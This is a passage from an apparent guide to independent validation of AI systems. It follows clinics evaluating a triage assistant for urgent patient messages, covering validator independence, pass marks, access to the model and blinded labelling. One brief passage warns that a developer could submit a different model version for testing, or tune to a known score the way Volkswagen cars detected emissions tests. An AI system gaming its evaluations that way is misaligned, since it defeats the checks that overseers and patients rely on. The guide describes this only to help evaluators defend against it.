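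Regulated products don't automatically need an outside assessment either. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), preserves the manufacturer's option to rely on harmonised standards instead, where a product law allows this. If the clinics were in the EU, their assistant might count as both a medical device and an emergency triage system, which is one of the listed uses. The provider would then follow the medical-device route.

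A provider that needs a notified body can normally choose any of them. One exception is biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, which a public authority assesses. The 2026 amendments added another for some systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, such as a biometric system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, the Commission chooses a notified body to do the assessment on its behalf, but the provider still pays that body directly.

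### The parts of independence

A buyer can assess a validator's independence by checking who selects the validator, who pays it, who sets the scope, who can block publication, and whether it helped build the model.

A vendor that selects and pays its validator has strong influence over it. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to give high ratings. A vendor can likewise try several validators and show customers only the report it likes.

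Whoever sets the scope of a validation can get a good result without altering any numbers. If the assistant's vendor set a scope that left out the messages the filter blocks, even an honest validator would report a higher sensitivity than the clinics would see in practice.

A company's right to block publication of a review matters even when the company doesn't use it. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review but didn't, which is reassuring about that review. But the public may never hear of reviews that companies do veto, so outsiders can't tell how typical the published ones are.

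Validators who helped build a model are checking their own work, as the Norwegian students were when they tested the detector that Workado later sold. A consultancy can end up doing the same if it advises a vendor on how to fix the faults it found and then tests the fixes. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI evaluators.

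### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report, although it comes from audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

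Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm, which the plant chose and paid. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Yet audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the pollution readings, which suggests that auditors weren't taking all of them.

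The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers had randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, while 240 carried on as before. For the first group they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
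- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- In the second year the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

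Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of plants under the old system. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, a drop of 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's own reports under the two systems. So the new rules changed how auditors behaved, and the improvement didn't depend on removing the bad ones. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the dirtiest plants making most of the reduction.

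The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts support one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could pay its auditor on the side for a good report. Without random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, even with some risk of getting caught.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They apply most closely to AI when a vendor hires the validator. If the clinics hire the validator themselves, a false pass hurts them, so the main conflict of interest is missing. Repeat checks should be easier for AI in one respect, because a second validator can rerun the same version of the assistant on the same stored messages, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But two honest groups of nurses may disagree about which messages were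 urgent, so a mismatch is weaker evidence of false reporting than it was in Gujarat. The state also fixed which pollutants auditors measured there. If an AI vendor can influence what goes into a test, rerunning the test may confirm the result without revealing that the test was badly scoped.

The clinics could use part of the design cheaply by asking a second team to recheck a random fifth of the messages, without telling the first team which ones. They should also re-examine any result just above the pass mark.

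### Hiring audits in New York City

A mandate for independent audits can achieve little if its scope is too narrow. A 2021 New York City law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law does not require anyone to check whether the tool picks good employees, so an employer can comply fully without validating the tool's performance.

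Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found audit reports from 18 and the notices to job applicants that the law also requires from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, an article from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, says the law appears to be too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour. Making the auditors more independent would not have helped much, because most employers in the sample had no published audit.

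### The Coalition for Health AI's laboratories

The most ambitious plan for outside validation in American medicine failed before its network opened. At the end of 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group whose members include hospitals and technology companies, proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* a nationwide network of "assurance labs." The network would have let hospitals buy models that a qualified outsider had already tested. The Biden administration supported the idea, saying the FDA lacked the staff and resources for the work. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of roughly 30 labs that would reflect the country's geography and population.

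In October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas to discuss the plan. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, they were still asking who the laboratories' main customers would be, who would pay for validation, and how hospitals with little money would get the results. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

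There was no easy way to pay for validation. If vendors paid, they could shop for lenient laboratories. If hospitals paid, poorer ones might go without, and each hospital would be tempted to wait for another to buy the test. The remaining option, public funding, was politically unlikely.

Opposition had begun in 2024, when Republican lawmakers warned the FDA against outsourcing its role to a group that did not guarantee small businesses a say in its governance. Critics, including the venture capital firm a16z, argued that large members such as Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic would gain control over which products reached the market. Two federal health officials gave up their non-voting seats on CHAI's board that July. In October 2025 the Trump administration's deputy health secretary and its FDA commissioner accused CHAI of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body and refused to make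 taxpayers fund assurance labs. Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition.

That attack can't have ended the plan, because Anderson dates the collapse to around the start of 2025, though CHAI announced no change of direction until June. He says the plan failed because CHAI had expected doctors and nurses to be most interested in tests before purchase, when they cared more about monitoring models already in use. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals told him that it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. His explanation serves his own interests, since it plays down the political fight, but it fits the trouble over payment, because it would have been hard to find anyone to pay for a service that few hospitals wanted.

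CHAI now steers members towards companies that help hospitals manage their own AI. These companies can be useful, but a hospital that buys a monitoring tool still has no outsider's judgement of the model. CHAI itself may not be fully independent either. One startup told Fierce Healthcare that some startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. If CHAI recommends any of those startups, it has a financial stake in its own recommendations.

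Smaller versions of the idea have survived. In 2025, BeeKeeper AI partnered with CHAI to test different vendors' heart-failure models on data from two medical schools. The American Heart Association is working on a laboratory for models that predict heart disease and related conditions. Data, experts and customers are probably easier to find for one group of diseases than for all of medicine.

### Plans for vetting validators

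In its 2025 roadmap, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use (a bias audit, for example), and accrediting their firms. It decided to start with professionals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. It worried that certifying processes would be slow and costly, and would imply agreement on methods where none exists. Certifying professionals is also difficult, because nobody has settled which skills they need and few training courses have practical value. BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, is now leading this work. A certificate could eventually show the clinics that a validator is qualified, but not who selected or paid that person. The roadmap does not cover certifying AI products.

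The European Commission's AI Office proposes to score outside evaluators on both qualifications and independence, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. An independent evaluator would be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The office presented the plan in July 2026 to experts from 19 organisations, who were broadly positive but raised concerns and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. Scoring can reflect degrees of independence, but if the office simply added the marks together, an evaluator that depended on the provider's money could make up for it with high qualifications. The plan covers only evaluators of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", so it won't help anyone choose a validator for a triage assistant.

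More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outsiders who work inside frontier AI companies. They ask that:

- evaluators keep editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings;
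- companies bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements;
- evaluators can publish their findings and evidence, subject only to time-limited redactions for reasons such as security and privacy;
- companies don't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and funding continues after them;
- evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees.

These conditions are stricter about publication and contingent fees than most current arrangements, but they still let the company choose its evaluator, which was part of the problem in Gujarat. The letter also calls for secure funding but doesn't specify a source. Many of the signatories run evaluation organisations, so they know the obstacles well but would also benefit from what they are asking for. Kalkar and colleagues worry instead that embedding evaluators will lead evaluation to serve developers'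 purposes and neglect everyone else's.

Several US states are trying a more formal approach, based on licensed "independent verification organisations". A California law from September 2026 lets organisations earn this status by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but companies don't have to use them. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers and only for catastrophic risks. Connecticut's pilot is more relevant to the clinics, because up to five approved organisations will assess AI systems in use. Companies that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" (the law's term) in civil cases. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed assessment schemes could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen in Connecticut if a patient sued over a missed emergency and the vendor defended itself with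 a certificate from a weak test.

Kalkar and colleagues think most of these laws focus too much on frontier models and catastrophes. They want verification to cover particular systems in particular settings, and findings for one setting would not automatically apply to another. AI companies would pay into a compulsory fund, and a separate administrator would choose the evaluator for each job. Companies could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or without the right qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. An oversight body would recheck a selection of evaluations, some of them chosen at random.

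This is close to the Gujarat design, but it would need many more institutions. The Gujarat researchers worked with an existing regulator and its list of certified auditors. Kalkar and colleagues would add a designation body, a fund administrator, certifiers and an arbitration authority, and they acknowledge that many of the necessary bodies don't exist. Lawmakers would also have to force companies to pay. The plan is promising for models that affect many people, but a group of clinics choosing an assistant next month will have to check a validator's independence for itself.

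### Questions for a prospective validator

- How much of your income over the past three years came from this vendor, and do you hope to work for it again?
- Have you or your colleagues helped build this model, or sold the vendor advice about it?
- Does any part of your fee depend on the result?
- Who decides which cases go into the test, and can the vendor remove any?
- Will you test the whole system that we will use, with its filters on?
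- Who on your team knows this kind of work, and who knows statistics?
- If you are accredited, which body accredited you, and for which methods?
- What has the vendor refused to show you, and will your report list it?
- Can anyone delay, edit or block the report, and may we publish it?
- Are you willing to report that the evidence is insufficient?
- Will you let a second team recheck a random sample of your results?
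- When did you last fail a model, and what did the client do about it?

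## Fixing the claim, the pass mark and the access before testing

The vendor claims in its brochure that the clinics' assistant "catches 97% of urgent messages". A validator can't test that claim yet, because nobody outside the vendor knows whose messages it used, who decided which ones were urgent, or whether the filter was on. Before testing starts, the clinics and their validator have to agree on what the claim means, what result would be good enough, and what the vendor must let the validator see.

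### Turning a sales claim into a testable one

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Suppose the vendor says it tested the model without the filter, on messages to a large city hospital. The clinics need to know how the assistant handles their own patients' messages with the filter on, so they write the claim out in full.

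| Part of the claim | In the brochure | In the clinics' version |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Catches urgent messages" | Sort each message as urgent (a nurse reads it within an hour) or non-urgent (it waits until the next working day) |
| Users | Nothing | The clinics' nurses, who see the sorted list and can move a message |
| Population | "Patients" | Registered patients aged 18 or over who write in English |
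| Setting | Nothing | Messages that arrive through the website during opening hours |
| Version and configuration | The product's name | The exact model version, instructions, filter and alarm threshold, and what happens to blocked messages |
| Comparator | Nothing | The receptionist who now skims the messages and passes worrying ones to a nurse |
| Excluded uses | Nothing | Messages about children, photographs, and giving advice to patients |

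Exclusions protect patients only if the clinics act on them, for example by sending every message about a child straight to a nurse. Exclusions can also make a product look better than it is. If the vendor wants to leave out messages that are "too vague to classify", the validator should first count them and check how many were urgent.

A test result applies to this whole description, not to everything sold under the same brand. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) points out that even an ordinary medical test's accuracy typically varies with the setting and the way doctors use it. Language models add more sources of variation. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) counts the prompt format, the model's settings and the context in which it runs as part of what a test measures. According to OpenAI, a model may finish a task it never completes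 in a simpler set-up if the software around it saves its progress and retries failed steps. The clinics can therefore learn little about their assistant from another vendor's good result with the same underlying model.

The version also matters because a developer could deliberately submit one version for testing and sell another, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) warn in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, so that evaluators could tell versions apart without learning how the model works. The clinics could write the identifier into the contract and check it again once the assistant is in use.

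Regulators sometimes leave out these details too. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools don't specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Two competent auditors could therefore test different things at the same employer and both comply.

### Choosing the comparator

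Suppose the assistant, with its filter on, catches 93% of urgent messages. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the clinics would do without it. If the receptionist catches 85%, the assistant would catch 80 more of every 1,000 urgent messages. A free list of warning phrases such as "chest pain" might catch 80%, in which case the clinics would be paying the vendor's fee for a gain of 13 percentage points. The vendor would probably prefer to compare the assistant with nurses who read messages in order of arrival and reach only 30% of the urgent ones within the hour, because almost any product would look good against that baseline.

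Korevaar and colleagues say that an expensive new test should be substantially more accurate than the cheap one it replaces. To compare their accuracy, the validator should test the assistant, the receptionist and the phrase list on the same messages, since one batch may be harder than another. The receptionist should have the usual time and interruptions. If the receptionist caught 96%, an assistant could reach a respectable pass mark and still leave patients worse off.

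### Deriving a pass mark from the costs of errors

Korevaar and colleagues recommend basing the minimum sensitivity and specificity on what happens to people after each kind of error. Their example is a study of rules for diagnosing sore throats in children. About 35 in 100 of these children have a bacterial infection that needs antibiotics. Several experts thought the rules should catch at least 80 to 90% of these cases. The researchers chose a minimum sensitivity of 85%, which would mean about 30 justified prescriptions. They also wanted to reduce prescriptions from at least 60 per 100 children to no more than 40. That allowed ten unnecessary prescriptions among the 65 children without the infection, which requires a specificity of about 85%.

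None of the six rules passed. One exceeded 85% on both measures, but its confidence intervals extended below 85%, so the researchers judged it insufficient.

The clinics can do a similar calculation. Suppose they receive 20,000 messages a year, of which 1,000 are urgent. They could hire enough nurses to read everything within an hour, so the assistant has to be better value than that. If its specificity is 90%, it correctly leaves 17,100 of the 19,000 routine messages in the slow queue and saves nurses from reading them urgently. If its sensitivity is also 90%, it misses 100 urgent messages. The two sides balance when

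0.90 × 19,000 = 171 × 0.10 × 1,000

so the clinics break even if they consider one missed urgent message about as bad as 171 unnecessary urgent readings. If they consider a miss twice as bad, they can accept only 50 misses, and the minimum sensitivity rises to 95%. People may find it easier to answer the equivalent question of how likely a message must be to be urgent before a nurse should read it within the hour. A weight of 171 corresponds to a chance of a little under 0.6%.

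The calculation also shows why a pass mark can't be copied from one setting to another. *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients* applies the same formula to Galleri, a test for many kinds of cancer. In one group of patients with symptoms of possible lung cancer, the test had practically no chance of being useful. Cancer was common in this group, and doctors would refer a patient even at a low risk, so a test had to be very sensitive for a negative result to make skipping a referral safe. Specificity matters more where cases are rarer.

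A weak comparator can make even a careful calculation worthless. *Detection of MCM5 as a novel non-invasive aid*, a study of a test for endometrial and ovarian tumours, uses a different formula to judge whether a test is likely to be useful:

sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) > (1 − p) ÷ p × r

Here p is the share of people who have the disease, and r is the cost of a false alarm divided by the benefit of catching a case. For the clinics, p is 5% and r is 1/171, so the right-hand side is about 0.11. Flagging messages by tossing a coin gives a left-hand side of 1, so it passes easily. This happens because the formula compares a test with flagging nobody. When a miss is so much worse than a false alarm, even random flagging is better than leaving every message until the next day.

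### The clinics' criterion

After discussing the costs, the clinics write down their acceptance criterion: **the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must be at least 90%**.

The clinics use the lower end of the interval because a measured sensitivity of 90% could easily come from an assistant whose true sensitivity is 86%. Cen and Alur compare this kind of choice to a legal presumption, which determines who has to prove what. The clinics presume that the assistant isn't good enough until the evidence shows otherwise. If they presumed it was good enough, an assistant that caught only 17 of 20 urgent messages would pass, because the interval would run from about 64% to 95%, which doesn't rule out 90%. A vendor would then benefit from a smaller test. Under the clinics' rule, an assistant that really catches 93% needs a test with enough urgent messages to have a good chance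 of passing.

Some regulators set pass marks in a similar way. According to *Clinical Evaluation of an Immunochromatographic-Based IgM/IgG Antibody Assay*, South Korea's drug safety ministry requires a covid-19 antibody test to have a measured sensitivity of at least 80%, with the lower end of the interval at 70% or above. The figures for specificity are 95% and 90%.

Korevaar and colleagues explain that a criterion for sensitivity is usually pointless by itself, because anyone can raise sensitivity by lowering the threshold. An assistant that flagged every message would catch all the urgent ones. So the clinics also require the lower end of the interval for specificity to be at least 90%. With specificity at least that high, the nurses would face at most 1,900 false alarms a year, or about eight each working day, which they say they can manage.

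The clinics should choose the pass mark, with nurses, doctors and patients taking part, because it depends on how much harm they will accept. The validator can do the arithmetic and warn them if no existing product is likely to pass, but it shouldn't decide how many missed emergencies are tolerable. The vendor can point out practical problems, but it has an interest in a low pass mark. If the vendor persuaded the clinics to accept 75%, an honest validator could certify an assistant that left a quarter of urgent messages until the next day.

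### Why the criterion comes before the results

Researchers who choose a pass mark after seeing their results can usually find one that the results meet. *Tumor apparent diffusion coefficient combined with the lipid-to-creatine ratio*, a 2026 study, reports that a model for telling two kinds of brain tumour apart had a sensitivity of 94.7% and a specificity of 80.0% at one cut-off, and 73.7% and 91.1% at another. A seller could advertise the higher sensitivity to one customer and the higher specificity to the next. The researchers had not decided beforehand what level of risk would lead a doctor to act, and they acknowledge that their analysis therefore can't establish that the model is clinically useful.

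Few researchers fix a standard in advance. Korevaar and colleagues cite a review of 126 published studies of diagnostic accuracy, in which only 12% reported a statistical test of a hypothesis related to the study's aims. They warn that without such a hypothesis, researchers can present mediocre results as success.

The clinics should date the criterion, give copies to the validator and the vendor, and record the reasons for any later change. They should also decide in advance how to score awkward cases. For example, if the filter blocks an urgent message, they could count it as a miss unless the system sends the message to a nurse.

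Telling the vendor the pass mark has a risk: developers who know how a model will be scored may improve the score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and ran their emission controls properly only during those tests. But if the clinics hid the pass mark, the vendor could reasonably suspect them of changing it. It is better to disclose the pass mark and keep the test messages secret.

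### What each level of access lets a validator conclude

| Access | What a validator can conclude | What this access alone leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often the assistant sorts the tested messages correctly | Why it fails, and whether another threshold would work better |
| Logs and confidence scores | Which component lost a message, whether the scores are well calibrated, and what a new threshold would do | Whether the vendor trained the model on the test messages |
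| Development data and documentation | Whether training and test messages overlap, and which patients the vendor had little data on | How the finished assistant behaves |
| Model internals | Sometimes, why it makes a certain mistake or whether it has hidden abilities | How often it fails on the clinics' patients |

Researchers disagree about how much access an outsider needs. Cen and Alur argue that outsiders must at least be able to put their own questions to the finished model. They compare this to crash-testing a car, and access to the model's internals to inspecting every component. Access to training data and methods can't replace testing the finished model, because the same data or method can produce models that behave differently. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the model's outputs. With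 access to the internals, auditors can mount stronger attacks and interpret the model more thoroughly, and with documentation they can design better-targeted tests.

The two positions are closer than they look. Cen and Alur accept that outputs can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest for flaws that ordinary use rarely exposes, which matter most in safety testing. The clinics want an average over ordinary messages, and outputs on a representative sample measure that directly. After outputs, their validator should ask for logs and confidence scores. The logs would show whether the filter or the model lost a message, which determines who has to fix it. Scores can save time when a language model answers the same message differently on different runs. Bucknall and colleagues note that a validator who can see the probability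 of each answer doesn't need to repeat the question many times to estimate the average.

A good result can be weaker evidence of a model's ability if the model was developed on similar data. OpenAI's GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in a specialised graphics language. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this is less impressive if the training data contained many such drawings, and the internet has plenty of them. Likewise, the assistant might do well on the clinics' old messages because the vendor had trained it on them.

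Documentation helps a validator decide where to look. Cen and Alur cite Facebook, which around 2017 weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when ranking posts. Its data scientists later found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the weights couldn't have predicted exactly what would happen, but could have asked Facebook to justify them. If the documents show that the vendor rewarded the assistant for reducing nurses' workload, the validator should look especially hard for missed emergencies.

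The validator also needs enough time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate matters to negotiate. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, although under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators with so little time often can't repair a faulty set-up and run the test again. The developer may also change the model during a long test, so the clinics should ask the vendor to freeze a version.

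### Protecting the model and the messages

The vendor has reason to limit access, because a skilled outsider can work out details of a model's design even from the probabilities attached to its outputs. The clinics also need to protect their messages, which are confidential and lose their value as a test if the vendor trains on them. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and argue that most proposed solutions protect only the developer. Evaluators usually reach a model through the developer's own servers, where the developer could record every question. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't keep the data, but an evaluator may not be able to verify this. Because they were worried about leaks, ARC-AGI's creators tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of their reasoning questions and withheld the fully private set.

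A protected test environment allows the model to be tested on the messages without revealing the model to the validator or the messages to the vendor. One kind uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip that encrypts data so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and that can certify which program it is running. The vendor and the validator first agree on a test program. The vendor sends in the encrypted model, the validator sends in the encrypted messages, and only the agreed results come out. The certificate can also help confirm which version of the model the validator tested.

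This technology is still immature. In an early demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues describe, evaluators could run only benchmarks, and they learned the model's architecture while doing so. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone has to be online at the same time. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes adding a standard interface that would let evaluators study signals from inside a model without seeing its parameters. It also proposes controls on what evaluators could take out.

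A simpler solution is an intermediary who sees both sides' material. This needs no new technology, but the vendor has to give up some control and both sides have to trust the same person or organization. The clinics might have to accept a weaker arrangement, because their assistant depends on a large AI company's model that they can't move. They could remove identifying details from the messages, get a written promise that nobody will store them, and hold some messages back for a later test.

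Secrecy can also make a test worse. METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic said afterwards that it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known their approach. The clinics can get some of that help by giving the vendor a set of practice messages, which the validator leaves out of the final test.

### Why access alone is not evidence

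In September 2026, the heads of several frontier AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access much closer to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes this as access to internal systems, staff and documentation, and recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the results are useful. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promise but warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims.

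That proposal applies equally to performance. A result is good evidence for a claim only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. Suppose one validator spends a month at the vendor's office, reads the code, talks to the engineers and finds nothing wrong. The validator might also have found nothing wrong with an assistant that caught only 80% of urgent messages. A second validator sees only the assistant's answers to a representative sample that includes 400 urgent messages. An assistant that caught only 80% of urgent messages would almost certainly fail that test, so a pass would be much stronger evidence.

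Too little access can still ruin a test, for instance if the vendor picks which answers the validator sees. Readers of a report therefore need to know what access the validator had, which Casper and colleagues consider necessary for interpreting any audit. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators inside AI companies to disclose their access, their methods and the terms of the evaluation.

### A prototype for third-party assurance

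Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University included access in the grading of their prototype framework for third-party assurance, which they presented at a conference in June 2026. The lowest of its four overall grades is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", so an assessor without enough access must report that instead of passing or failing the system. The other grades range from falling short of baseline expectations to meeting the best current practice.

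The researchers began with gaps in existing tools. They wanted a framework that would cover both process and outcomes, include everyone involved from start to finish, give clear instructions, recommend improvements, and have some evidence that it works. It has four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to use AI through to monitoring;
- interview questions for six groups, including leaders, developers, users and the people the system affects;
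- a grid for rating process and outcomes separately at each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading";
- a template for the final report.

They tried it on two systems in large organisations. At a private firm, they interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. They revised the questions based on those interviews, then interviewed seven people at a public agency that was testing a tool for allocating housing assistance. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions.

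The interviews did uncover problems. Leaders at the firm had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show they were doing something with AI, and nobody had consulted its intended users enough. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the agency, a user wanted to know how the housing tool would affect people but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had left gaps in knowledge of both projects. The researchers concluded that when resources are limited, assurance may be most valuable before anyone builds the system.

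Most of the experts found the framework comprehensive and expected it to be usable. But a housing worker struggled with some questions and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all. One expert found the framework too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A third expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

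The experts judged a presentation, and some came from the researchers' own professional network. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored a centre that helped fund the work. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say a real test of effectiveness would need a long-term randomised study. They did not collect data on the model's performance in either pilot, so they have not yet tried the part of the framework that rates outcomes on any model's actual results.

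## Testing the model and analysing the results

The clinics have dated their pass mark and agreed on access, so their validator can start testing. The 97% in the vendor's brochure came from a test without the filter. For the whole system, the vendor claims 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, measured on messages from other customers, 30% of which were urgent. About 80% of the messages it flagged in that test were urgent.

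### Getting messages the vendor has not used

At the clinics only 5% of messages are urgent. With the same sensitivity and specificity, most flags there would be wrong:

| In 2,000 messages | Vendor's set (30% urgent) | Clinics (5% urgent) |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 600 | 100 |
| Urgent messages flagged (95%) | 570 | 95 |
| Routine messages flagged (10%) | 140 | 190 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 33% |

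The assistant performs equally well in both columns, but it receives many more routine messages at the clinics, so it gets more of them wrong. The same happens with ordinary medical tests. *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (2026) gives the example of a heart scan used to predict cardiovascular disease in people with type 2 diabetes. The scan has a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 68%, and 7.2% of the patients develop the disease, so only about 17% of positive results are correct.

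The validator therefore wants messages in their usual mix, and draws 6,000 at random from the 20,000 the clinics received over the past year. A random sample covers every clinic and every season, including the weeks when half the messages are about flu. Adding urgent messages from earlier years until there were enough of them would take less work, but the validator would then have to reweight the results to the usual mix, as *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* argues for studies that oversample people with a disease.

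The vendor built the assistant on other customers' messages, so the clinics' messages are new to it. The validator does not let the vendor's engineers see the test messages, as the FDA recommends for test data. The vendor receives practice messages only from patients who are not in the test set, because someone with a long illness may send nearly the same message ten times. The validator leaves spelling mistakes in place, removes only messages that the written claim excludes, such as those about children, and records how many it removed.

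Many published tests of triage by language models use invented cases instead. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 50 such cases, some with misleading cues. *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?* (Paris, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 100 hypothetical referrals to eyelid and eye-socket specialists. Invented cases are good for testing rare emergencies. But whoever writes them decides how clear the symptoms are and how common each condition is, so the results can't show how often a flag will be right in a real inbox. The samples are also small. If a model gets 46 of 50 cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 81% to 97%. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications* (Shifa,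 Ali and Foulger, 2025) is closer to the clinics' test because it used real messages from patients in central Illinois, labelled by physicians.

### Deciding which messages were urgent

To score the assistant, the validator needs a reference standard, and the clinics' records don't contain one. The validator therefore asks nurses whether someone should have read each message within an hour, given what the patient wrote and what the medical record contained at the time. The validator doesn't tell the nurses what happened next, because with hindsight a vague complaint of indigestion can look like an obvious heart attack. The validator can check separately whether any patients with "routine" messages ended up in hospital.

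Two nurses from outside the clinics each label all 6,000 messages without seeing the other's labels or the assistant's output. At 30 seconds a message, this takes 100 hours in total. Suppose they agree that 240 messages are urgent and 5,610 are routine, and disagree about the other 150. A senior doctor, who also hasn't seen the assistant's output, settles the disagreements and labels 60 of those messages urgent, which brings the number of urgent messages to 300.

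The nurses agreed on 97.5% of messages, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because most messages are plainly routine. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

One nurse called 320 messages urgent and the other 310. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 90% of messages. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is about 0.75. The disagreement is clearer among the 390 messages that at least one nurse called urgent. Both nurses called only 62% of these urgent, and no assistant could agree with both of them on the rest.

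Blinding the nurses to the assistant's output is essential, because people tend to go along with a suggestion. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts annotating transcripts agreed with a language model 43.9% of the time when they worked on their own and 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a larger experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. The model scored much higher when the researchers tested it against those labels than against labels from people who had worked unaided.

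An effect of this size could easily change the result of the clinics' test. Suppose the assistant misses 21 of the 300 urgent messages, a sensitivity of 93%. If the nurses had seen its output and accepted ten of those misses as routine, its measured sensitivity would have been 279 out of 290, or 96%.

Labelling only the messages that the assistant flags, to save money, would also be a mistake. The nurses would find the false alarms but none of the missed emergencies, so the sensitivity would appear to be 100%. Labelling a random 500 of the unflagged messages as well would help a little, but the nurses would probably find only about two of the 21 missed emergencies among some 5,000 messages.

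### How many messages to test

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give a formula for the number of cases needed to estimate sensitivity with a chosen precision:

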